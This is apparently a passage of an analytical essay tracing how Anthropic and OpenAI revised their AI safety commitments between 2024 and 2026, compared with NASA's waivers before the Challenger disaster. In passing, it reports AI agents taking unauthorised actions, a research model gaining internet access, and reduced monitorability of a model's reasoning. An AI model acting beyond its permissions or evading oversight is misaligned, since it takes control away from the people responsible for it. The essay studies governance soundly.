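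Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, kept the main commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. But it made the exception much broader. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the danger. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

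Williams and Freund call this an escape clause and conclude that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. It allowed waivers on terms fixed in advance. In their account, Anthropic could still have used it in 2026 but chose not to.

The same version also softened the line on models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Under the 2023 policy, such a model would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. From October 2024, it would trigger only further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, needed ASL-3 protection.

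Anthropic also admitted some lapses. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy specified. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk. It promised to track its compliance better, but it also changed the rules it had failed to meet, extending the interval between tests to six months and relaxing the requirement for a margin. These changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests can be poor tests, but they followed the lapses and made the same conduct less likely to count as a lapse.

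### The stricter safeguards of May 2025

The first demanding safety commitment came due in the spring of 2025, as Anthropic's models approached the threshold for helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revised its safety policy twice in the weeks before it acted.

Version 2.1, of 31 March, dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company had built models at the level below. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had relied on a similar commitment when he defended the original policy to a critic, saying that the company would set conditions for halting after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.2, of 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. The previous text had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic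 argued that the relevant danger was large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of stealing a model would hardly affect that danger.

That same month, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it acted as if they had. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says the work was feasible at reasonable cost and that the policy led it to develop better classifiers than it otherwise would have.

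This is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can work. Anthropic carried out the required response even though it was burdensome and it was doubtful that the condition for it had been met. But the success is qualified, because Anthropic had just made the security standard easier to meet.

### Version 3.0 drops the unilateral pause

By February 2026 a second threshold was close. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised when launching the previous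 model.

Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic divided the policy into a plan it would follow whatever other companies did and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but it changed protection against theft by the most capable states, which the old policy had required at higher levels, to a recommendation.

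Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

- **It has a clear lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions, delaying if necessary.

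In return, Anthropic took on new publishing duties. It now issues a Risk Report every three to six months and must explain there why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If the explanation relies heavily on rivals being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals that Anthropic will grade in public but does not regard as hard commitments.

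Version 3.0 revised the rule for every future model instead of waiving it for one. Williams and Freund point out that it also changed the default. Under the old escape clause, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had added safeguards despite this uncertainty, but the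 uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

The company's second reason was that governments had done little. It had hoped that models reaching a threshold would prompt wider action, but political attention had shifted to competitiveness and growth.

The third was that one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

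Anthropic learned from using the policy that the thresholds were ambiguous, but it already knew that there were limits to what one company could do. By its own account, it had recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards might be impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. The promise to pause was meant for the situation in which safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic had changed its view of whether a pause would do any good, given that others would carry on. As of July 2026, it wrote that the situation in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue "has not yet arisen".

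Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that its biggest change was giving up the implied promise to pause. He argues that nobody knew enough to choose good binding commitments years in advance, and that the old ones gave staff a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could force the company to stop. He also thinks voluntary practices can be a model for regulation without being ironclad. He writes that the situation might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power.

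Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Using the clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

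### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the critics' case most fully in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 blog post that collects many of the arguments on both sides. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule, but concludes that the company broke promises that others had relied on.

His main evidence is how Anthropic's staff had described the policy. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

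The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that Anthropic and its staff used the apparent firmness of the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. He writes that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Others at the company conceded more. Drake Thomas, who thinks the new policy is better, wrote that the original text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the new version reflects. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself in the criticism. He said Hubinger's remark was not a good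 example. He also disclosed that staff had been discussing something like version 3 since at least January 2025, before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence based on the policy's wording, which had always allowed for amendment, and the company changed it openly. But the critics are right about what the policy led people to expect. A promise to stop even when stopping is hard is worth little if the company can withdraw it once stopping looks hard, and Anthropic's employees had described this promise as very valuable. Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break promises should answer for it.

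The critics also argue that Anthropic's new promises are worth less. Mowshowitz now reads them as statements of intent, and Habryka objects to the company using the word "committed" at all. One of Karnofsky's complaints was that people treated the policy as hard commitments and called any change a betrayal. Mowshowitz answers that this anger was how the commitments were enforced. If a company responds to the anger by dropping its commitments, nothing is left to enforce them.

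Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's framework, may now weaken their own without publishing more in return. They are less troubled by the loss of the promise to pause, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it, which reflects poorly on the company.

### Four more versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

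| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies that the threshold for automated research means doubling the pace of AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. States that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it. |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. |
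| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the timing of reports on individual models. |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Specifies that AI progress must actually speed up for the research threshold to be met. Requires Anthropic to disclose redactions, but guarantees the full Risk Reports to only 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. |

These changes gave outsiders some oversight, but many employees lost access to the complete reports less than five months after Anthropic had promised it to them. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also each ruled out an interpretation under which Anthropic would have reached the research threshold sooner. Anthropic has a good argument for the second change. The threshold is supposed to detect AI progress that feeds on itself, and there is less reason to expect runaway progress if AI's help only makes up for a slowdown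 elsewhere. But Anthropic made these changes as it was getting close to the threshold.

### The research threshold comes due

Anthropic did hold back some work that summer, though not because of a threshold. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by September. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) notes that, among leading companies, Anthropic was the second to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI.

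On 2 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet its threshold for automated research. The news briefing *Anthropic: We May Imminently Cross Our Own Red Line*, by Ghosts in the Machine (2026), adds that the company warned it might rewrite the policy, and that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it happened.

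Three days later, an outside review found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nonetheless agrees with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive unpublished data.

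On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

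Under its policy before February, Anthropic would have had to pause on reaching a comparable threshold if the required safeguards weren't ready, although it had never fully defined those safeguards. Under version 3.4, it had to pursue its own safety plan, which covers security research, monitoring of its AI development, tests of its models' behavior and outside review of its Risk Reports. It had to delay only if it was clearly ahead or if all its closest competitors had strong safeguards. Anthropic didn't need to waive the old line in November because it had revised that line more than eight months earlier.

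The declaration somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold before it judged that any released model had done so, and it would probably have hesitated longer if the announcement could have forced it to stop. But the announcement was in a document for investors, who may see rapid progress as good news.

The non-binding goals have had some effect too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of its target, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters.

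### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would use the time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

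In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also wants a law that would bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

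In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. Whether six weeks qualifies is debatable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected this to recover some of the lost time, according to a report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day, so investors did not seem to expect great harm.

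The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down, but much weaker evidence that a published safety line can make it do so, because Amodei presented the delay as a choice. If leading companies are usually only months apart, Anthropic will also rarely have the clear lead that would require it to wait.

### OpenAI and its first "Critical" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties safeguards to a model's abilities. A model rated High needs safeguards before release. According to the Korean summary *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a model rated Critical needs them during development as well. The April 2025 version went further and committed OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

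On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to rate Critical for cybersecurity. Its earlier models had rated High at most. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

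On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which Axios covered under the headline *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. In *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, Fadilpašić (2026) writes that Astra was paused about a month before its release for triggering safety protocols. This is the closest either company has come to stopping because a model reached one of its safety lines.

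The pause was short. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September, and OpenAI had released Astra by the next day. A Critical rating allows release if there are adequate safeguards, and OpenAI judged that it had them, so the release was not necessarily the waiver suggested by TechRadar's headline, which said that the company had released Astra "anyway". OpenAI had also announced new safety rules in August, so the fairest test would be to compare Astra's safeguards with the earlier rules. Whichever rules apply, OpenAI also reported in the system card a substantial decline in how well overseers could monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning, which is a reason for caution.

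OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it reported in November that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI now also requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release.

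## Does the argument carry over from a person to an AI company?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has clearly waived a safety line for one model while leaving the line in place for the next. Either might do so under pressure, and Ainslie's theory offers a reason to care about the first time. Applied to a company, the argument has five steps:

1. A company faces a series of similar temptations to train or release a model before the promised safeguards are ready.
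2. Each time, the added risk looks small beside the benefit at hand.
3. The safety line holds because people at the company expect it to hold.
4. A first waiver lowers that expectation.
5. Later waivers then become easier, even if the temptations are no greater.

The argument carries over to an AI company only by analogy, because Ainslie developed his theory for individual people, and experiments on smokers and dieters can't show what a company will do. But the comparison has some basis, since Ainslie took the idea of a bright line from lawyers and negotiators, and Anthropic's employees spoke of their policy as tying them to the mast.

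David Manheim, a LessWrong contributor, makes nearly the same argument without using Ainslie's theory. In the discussion of *Smokey, this is not 'Nam, or: already over the red line*, he tells a joke about people who move their reservoir's "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down five feet whenever the water gets too low. He thinks that drawing lines nobody will enforce only confirms that nobody will act when companies cross them. Manheim worries mainly that the public and governments will stop reacting, whereas the five steps concern people inside the company.

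### A conflict without a discount curve

A company doesn't need to discount hyperbolically for the argument to work, because its conflict can arise between people who gain from different decisions.

Suppose three teams take turns releasing a model. A team that skips a safeguard gains 10, but each of the three teams loses 4 from the added risk, so the team that skips comes out 6 ahead. If all three skip, each gains 10 and loses 12, so each ends up 2 worse off than if they had all kept the safeguards, even though none of them discounts the future.

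The first team still has a reason to keep its safeguard if skipping it would make the others more likely to skip theirs. Let p be the chance that each later team keeps the safeguard if the first team does, and q the chance if it doesn't. With two releases by other teams to come, the expected loss from skipping is 8 × (p − q), which equals the gain of 6 when p − q is 0.75. With four such releases, the loss equals the gain when p − q is 0.375. Ainslie's lecture-room game works the same way, and delay plays no part in it either.

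The argument carries over only if people at the company want the safeguards when they consider the releases together, but want to skip them when they consider each release alone. If a company adopted a safety line only to look good, Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects it to abandon the line once keeping it clearly becomes a burden. Nobody at the company would lose confidence in that case, because nobody there was relying on the line. People must also be unsure what the company will do later, or they would learn nothing from a waiver.

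A drinker who relapses suffers much of the harm personally, while an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company that caused it. In the example, each team counts only its own loss of 4. If every skipped safeguard also caused the public a loss of 100, the teams' calculations would stay the same. A company could therefore show perfect self-control, in Ainslie's sense, and still take risks that the public would refuse.

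### Why staff expect a line to hold

Karnofsky also provides some of the best evidence that expectations inside a company matter. Anthropic's policy required it to make its models resistant to "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whom the filters wrongly blocked, and outside partners had to run the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mainly because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance.

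This supports the third step in a modified form. Staff cooperated because they expected their colleagues to pursue the goal, and the threat of a halt in training seems to have mattered less. Karnofsky adds that the urgency disappeared when Anthropic turned to the next level of safeguards, which looked impossible to reach in time. In Ainslie's terms, p was already low, so people had little at stake, and the commitment to those safeguards lost much of its force before anyone waived it.

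A company also has few chances to build a record. A drinker may refuse a drink every evening, but Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and didn't declare another major threshold met until November 2026. Suppose a firm company waives its rules one time in a hundred and a soft one waives them half the time. An employee who starts out 50% sure the company is firm will be 66% sure after it keeps a rule once. If it waives a rule the next time, the employee's confidence falls to 4%. The person in the earlier example kept much more confidence after a lapse because five successes had come first. A first waiver could therefore be especially damaging at a young company, although long gaps between thresholds leave fewer later decisions for it to affect.

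### Colleagues, records and laws

People at a company can punish each other for a lapse, which a person's successive selves cannot do. Karnofsky mentions embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews as penalties for missing a safety goal. These penalties could keep staff following a rule even if they had begun to doubt it, as long as the leaders still wanted to impose them.

A company's staff also changes. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he later helped to replace, though he had worked with METR in 2023 on the general idea of such policies. A new leader can disown a predecessor's waiver more convincingly than a drinker can disown last week's drink, but newcomers can also disown a predecessor's promise, and may not know why anyone made it.

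Written records should make lapses harder to forget. Anthropic published a report on its stricter safeguards in 2025, and Karnofsky says colleagues considering a change often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Bénabou and Tirole's diary works similarly. But a record is useful only if the right people read it, and large organisations produce far more documents than anyone can read.

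The clearest difference from a personal rule is that an AI company also has legal duties. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for these duties, and that California requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Waiving a voluntary limit doesn't cancel those duties. But the laws largely leave the decision to pause to the companies, and the argument applies best to that decision.

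### The excuse that never runs out

The leading AI companies are usually close together, so a rival's progress is too common to be a safe exception to a company's rule. Mowshowitz expects rivals' behaviour to become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead. A company that accepts this excuse once should expect to accept it nearly every time, which amounts to giving up the rule.

Companies also struggle to check the excuse. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic can't easily learn what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. This seriously weakens any safety limit that depends on what rivals do, as it does flexible personal rules.

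But a rival's progress can also be a good reason for a company to waive its rule, so waiving it for that reason isn't automatically a lapse. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company prevents less harm by holding its own back, whereas a neighbour's drinking doesn't make a person's sobriety less valuable.

Rivals can set good precedents too. After OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Charbel Raphael argued on LessWrong that Anthropic was "defecting" by not also announcing a pause. He thought even a week-long pause would help make pausing normal in the industry. Anthropic later disclosed a partial pause. Karnofsky is more sceptical about cooperation, and thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a company that keeps a commitment may have little influence on the others, though a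 company that drops one may still give them an excuse.

### NASA's six waivers before Challenger

The Presidential Commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger reported in 1986 that NASA, the American space agency, had repeatedly waived its own safety restriction.

Two solid-fuel boosters, built in sections, helped lift the space shuttle off the ground. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between sections against hot gas, the second serving as a backup if the first failed. In December 1982, NASA officially stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup and recorded that a leak at one of these joints could destroy the shuttle and its crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983, a week before the next launch, it waived that requirement.

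By early 1984, hot gas had damaged O-rings on several flights. Engineers calculated that it could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA accepted the damage and kept flying. A flight in April 1985 showed that the calculation was wrong. When Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, took apart a nozzle joint that June, it found the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. Only the secondary ring, which was also damaged, had held back the gas.

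In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a "launch constraint". According to a 1980 letter from Marshall, such a constraint applied until engineers had resolved the problem or had good grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the flight. A handwritten note in the Presidential Commission's hearing record states that the project manager could lift the constraint. Mulloy waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

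NASA thought its own leak test was causing the damage. Before launch, technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty in the joint could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure to 200. But the stronger test also blew more holes in the putty, and hot gas could reach the rings through them. The nozzle joints had shown damage on 12% of flights before NASA first raised their test pressure from 50 pounds to 100, compared with 56% after that change and 88% at 200 pounds.

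Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at Thiokol had objected to launching in such cold weather. The joint that failed connected two sections of the right booster, but the launch constraint applied to a different joint, at the nozzle. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on both joints, since engineers had used similar calculations for both and the calculations for one had just proved wrong. If NASA had treated the constraint as a ban on flying until it fixed the nozzle joint, Challenger would not have launched that day.

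The Presidential Commission found that the senior managers Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed by the time of Challenger's final reviews, so the constraint didn't come up. Mulloy called the closure an error. Thiokol had proposed closing the problem while its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell said he had been asked to do it.

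### Lost confidence or moving standards?

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette because each safe flight encouraged the agency to lower its standards a little further. The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to a different view. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls that she expected to find misconduct but changed her mind as she worked through NASA's records. To people at NASA, a launch constraint called for an extra review and a waiver was a signed exception that followed it, so they believed they were obeying the rules.

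Vaughan found that in flight after flight, engineers noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and then redefined it as an acceptable risk. After a successful flight, that decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage. She calls this the normalization of deviance, because conduct that later shocked outsiders had become normal inside NASA. The damage was also easier to accept because it seemed to cost little money. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes, because it was expensive when a booster sank.

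Vaughan is persuasive about what people at NASA believed, but the constraint still did not work. On four of the six flights for which Mulloy waived it, gas eroded O-rings at the nozzle. On the last two, gas got past a primary ring there again. The problem was recurring, even though the 1980 letter required good grounds to think that it would not.

The Challenger case is much better evidence of moving standards than of lost confidence. Ainslie's drinker learns something about their own will by breaking a resolution, whereas in Vaughan's account NASA's staff thought each safe return taught them something about the seals. Many of them couldn't have lost faith in the launch constraint because they didn't know it existed. Nor did they stop expecting NASA to delay launches for safety. NASA postponed Challenger's last flight three times and the shuttle flight before it seven times, and the booster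 engineers who opposed the final launch had earlier caused a two-month delay.

The damage did seem to become easier to accept. NASA's top-level review in July 1985 discussed the failed nozzle seal, but the November review didn't mention the damage from October's flight. Vaughan attributes such changes to routine and to the loss of detail as information moved up the hierarchy. Day-long arguments among engineers became a two-page summary that senior managers covered in ten minutes.

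The process can also continue after the staff changes. Vaughan (2015), in a new preface to *The Challenger Launch Decision*, discusses how similar decision-making led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, seventeen years after Challenger.

An AI company could therefore reach the fifth step without the fourth, accepting more and more risk while its staff sincerely believed it was keeping its rules. A commenter on *Smokey, this is not 'Nam* describes a possible example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The company asked 16 technical staff whether the model could, with some further work, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five thought it probably could or already did. Anthropic questioned those five again, decided they had misunderstood the threshold or been too optimistic, and reported that none of the 16 thought the model had reached it. The corrections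 may all have been right. But the commenter objects that Anthropic didn't question the other eleven again, and checking only the answers that would trigger stricter rules makes a model more likely to be judged below the threshold.

### When keeping a line does harm

Karnofsky responds to worries about precedent by arguing that companies should change badly chosen lines, and that treating every change as a betrayal can make them less safe. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change policies in general.

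Karnofsky gives examples from Anthropic. Its security commitments led it to concentrate on preventing theft of its model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that it therefore neglected duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Some staff thought the commitment required stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. He also felt the pressure not to declare a threshold crossed, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

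These are the organisational equivalents of legalism and compulsion in a person. They weaken the assumption that a company is always safer if it keeps its rules. They are good reasons to change a rule, but they don't show that any particular replacement is better.

Karnofsky's case for changing the policy early also depends on precedent. Anthropic could have waited until the old policy was about to stop it and then used the escape clause, but he feared that other companies would conclude they could drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He thought a reasoned revision made in advance would do less damage.

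That is probably right, but people can also learn to expect revisions. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who says Anthropic employees once reassured him that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When that no longer held, he says, they pointed to the scaling policy, which then changed too. Anthropic may never have formally promised to stay behind the frontier, but someone who has seen two assurances fail to hold has reason to trust a third less, even if the company carefully explains each change.

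### Telling a revision from a lapse

A drinker looking ten days ahead would reject many of the excuses that seem convincing when the bottle is close. Similarly, a company can test a change to its rules by asking whether it would have accepted the change before it knew which model would benefit. Nobody can rerun the decision, but some evidence can help answer the question.

Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before Anthropic adopted it. That timing makes the change look more like a revision than a last-minute excuse. But Anthropic already expected to face the harder thresholds within a few years, and it adopted the change as one of them drew near.

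The reason for the change also matters. Evidence that a danger is smaller than expected, or that a safeguard doesn't work, is a good reason to redraw a line. Finding that a safeguard is expensive is a weaker reason, because people usually know when they draw a line that keeping to it may be expensive. NASA kept flying after it had learned that the danger was greater than its engineers had calculated. Anthropic has said that it will try not to weaken its new safety goals simply because it can't carry them out, so outsiders can judge later changes by that standard.

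Somebody other than the person who wants the exception should be able to check the reason for it. Mulloy helped impose the launch constraint, had the power to lift it, and did so without his superiors knowing. Each year an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This would help expose a hidden waiver, but a company can adopt a worse rule while still following its procedures.

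The new line must also stop the company in at least one case that could plausibly arise. If the company could go ahead in every such case, it has abolished the line. That may sometimes be the right decision, but calling it a revision would mislead the people who rely on the rule. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead only narrowly passes this test.

A waiver can pass these tests too. A company might let a few approved researchers use a model without its usual filters to find the model's weaknesses. If the company had set the terms in advance and someone independent could check them, staff would have little reason to expect it to skip the filters at the next public release.

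### What later conduct would show

Lost confidence, moving standards and sound revision should lead to different behaviour after a company loosens a line.

| What happened | What staff expect afterwards | What the company does at later thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Lost confidence | More waivers | Waives other lines too, for smaller benefits and with less debate |
| Moving standards | That the company will keep its rules | Redefines the lines in small steps, comparing each with the last |
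| Sound revision | That the new line will hold | Stops when the new line requires it, even at a high cost |

Researchers could test the first of these by asking employees, anonymously and at regular intervals, how likely the company is to hold back a model in specified circumstances. If the parallel with personal rules is right, those estimates should fall after a waiver, most of all among people who can't check the reason for it. Outsiders' forecasts are less useful. Oliver Habryka set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%. But by then Anthropic had removed most of the commitments that could have forced a pause, so the figure doesn't measure how much people would trust a commitment that was still in place.

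Anthropic's conduct since February 2026 doesn't fit any one row. Its two clarifications of the research threshold could mean its standards are moving. But it also chose to delay its next model when no published rule required it to. Mowshowitz had written in April that he saw more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promises to take one later. If Anthropic keeps accepting such costly delays, safety will have depended less on published rules than the third step assumes.

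The clearest evidence against the parallel would be a company that openly waived a rule for one model but kept it for the next, even though breaking it again would have been at least as profitable.
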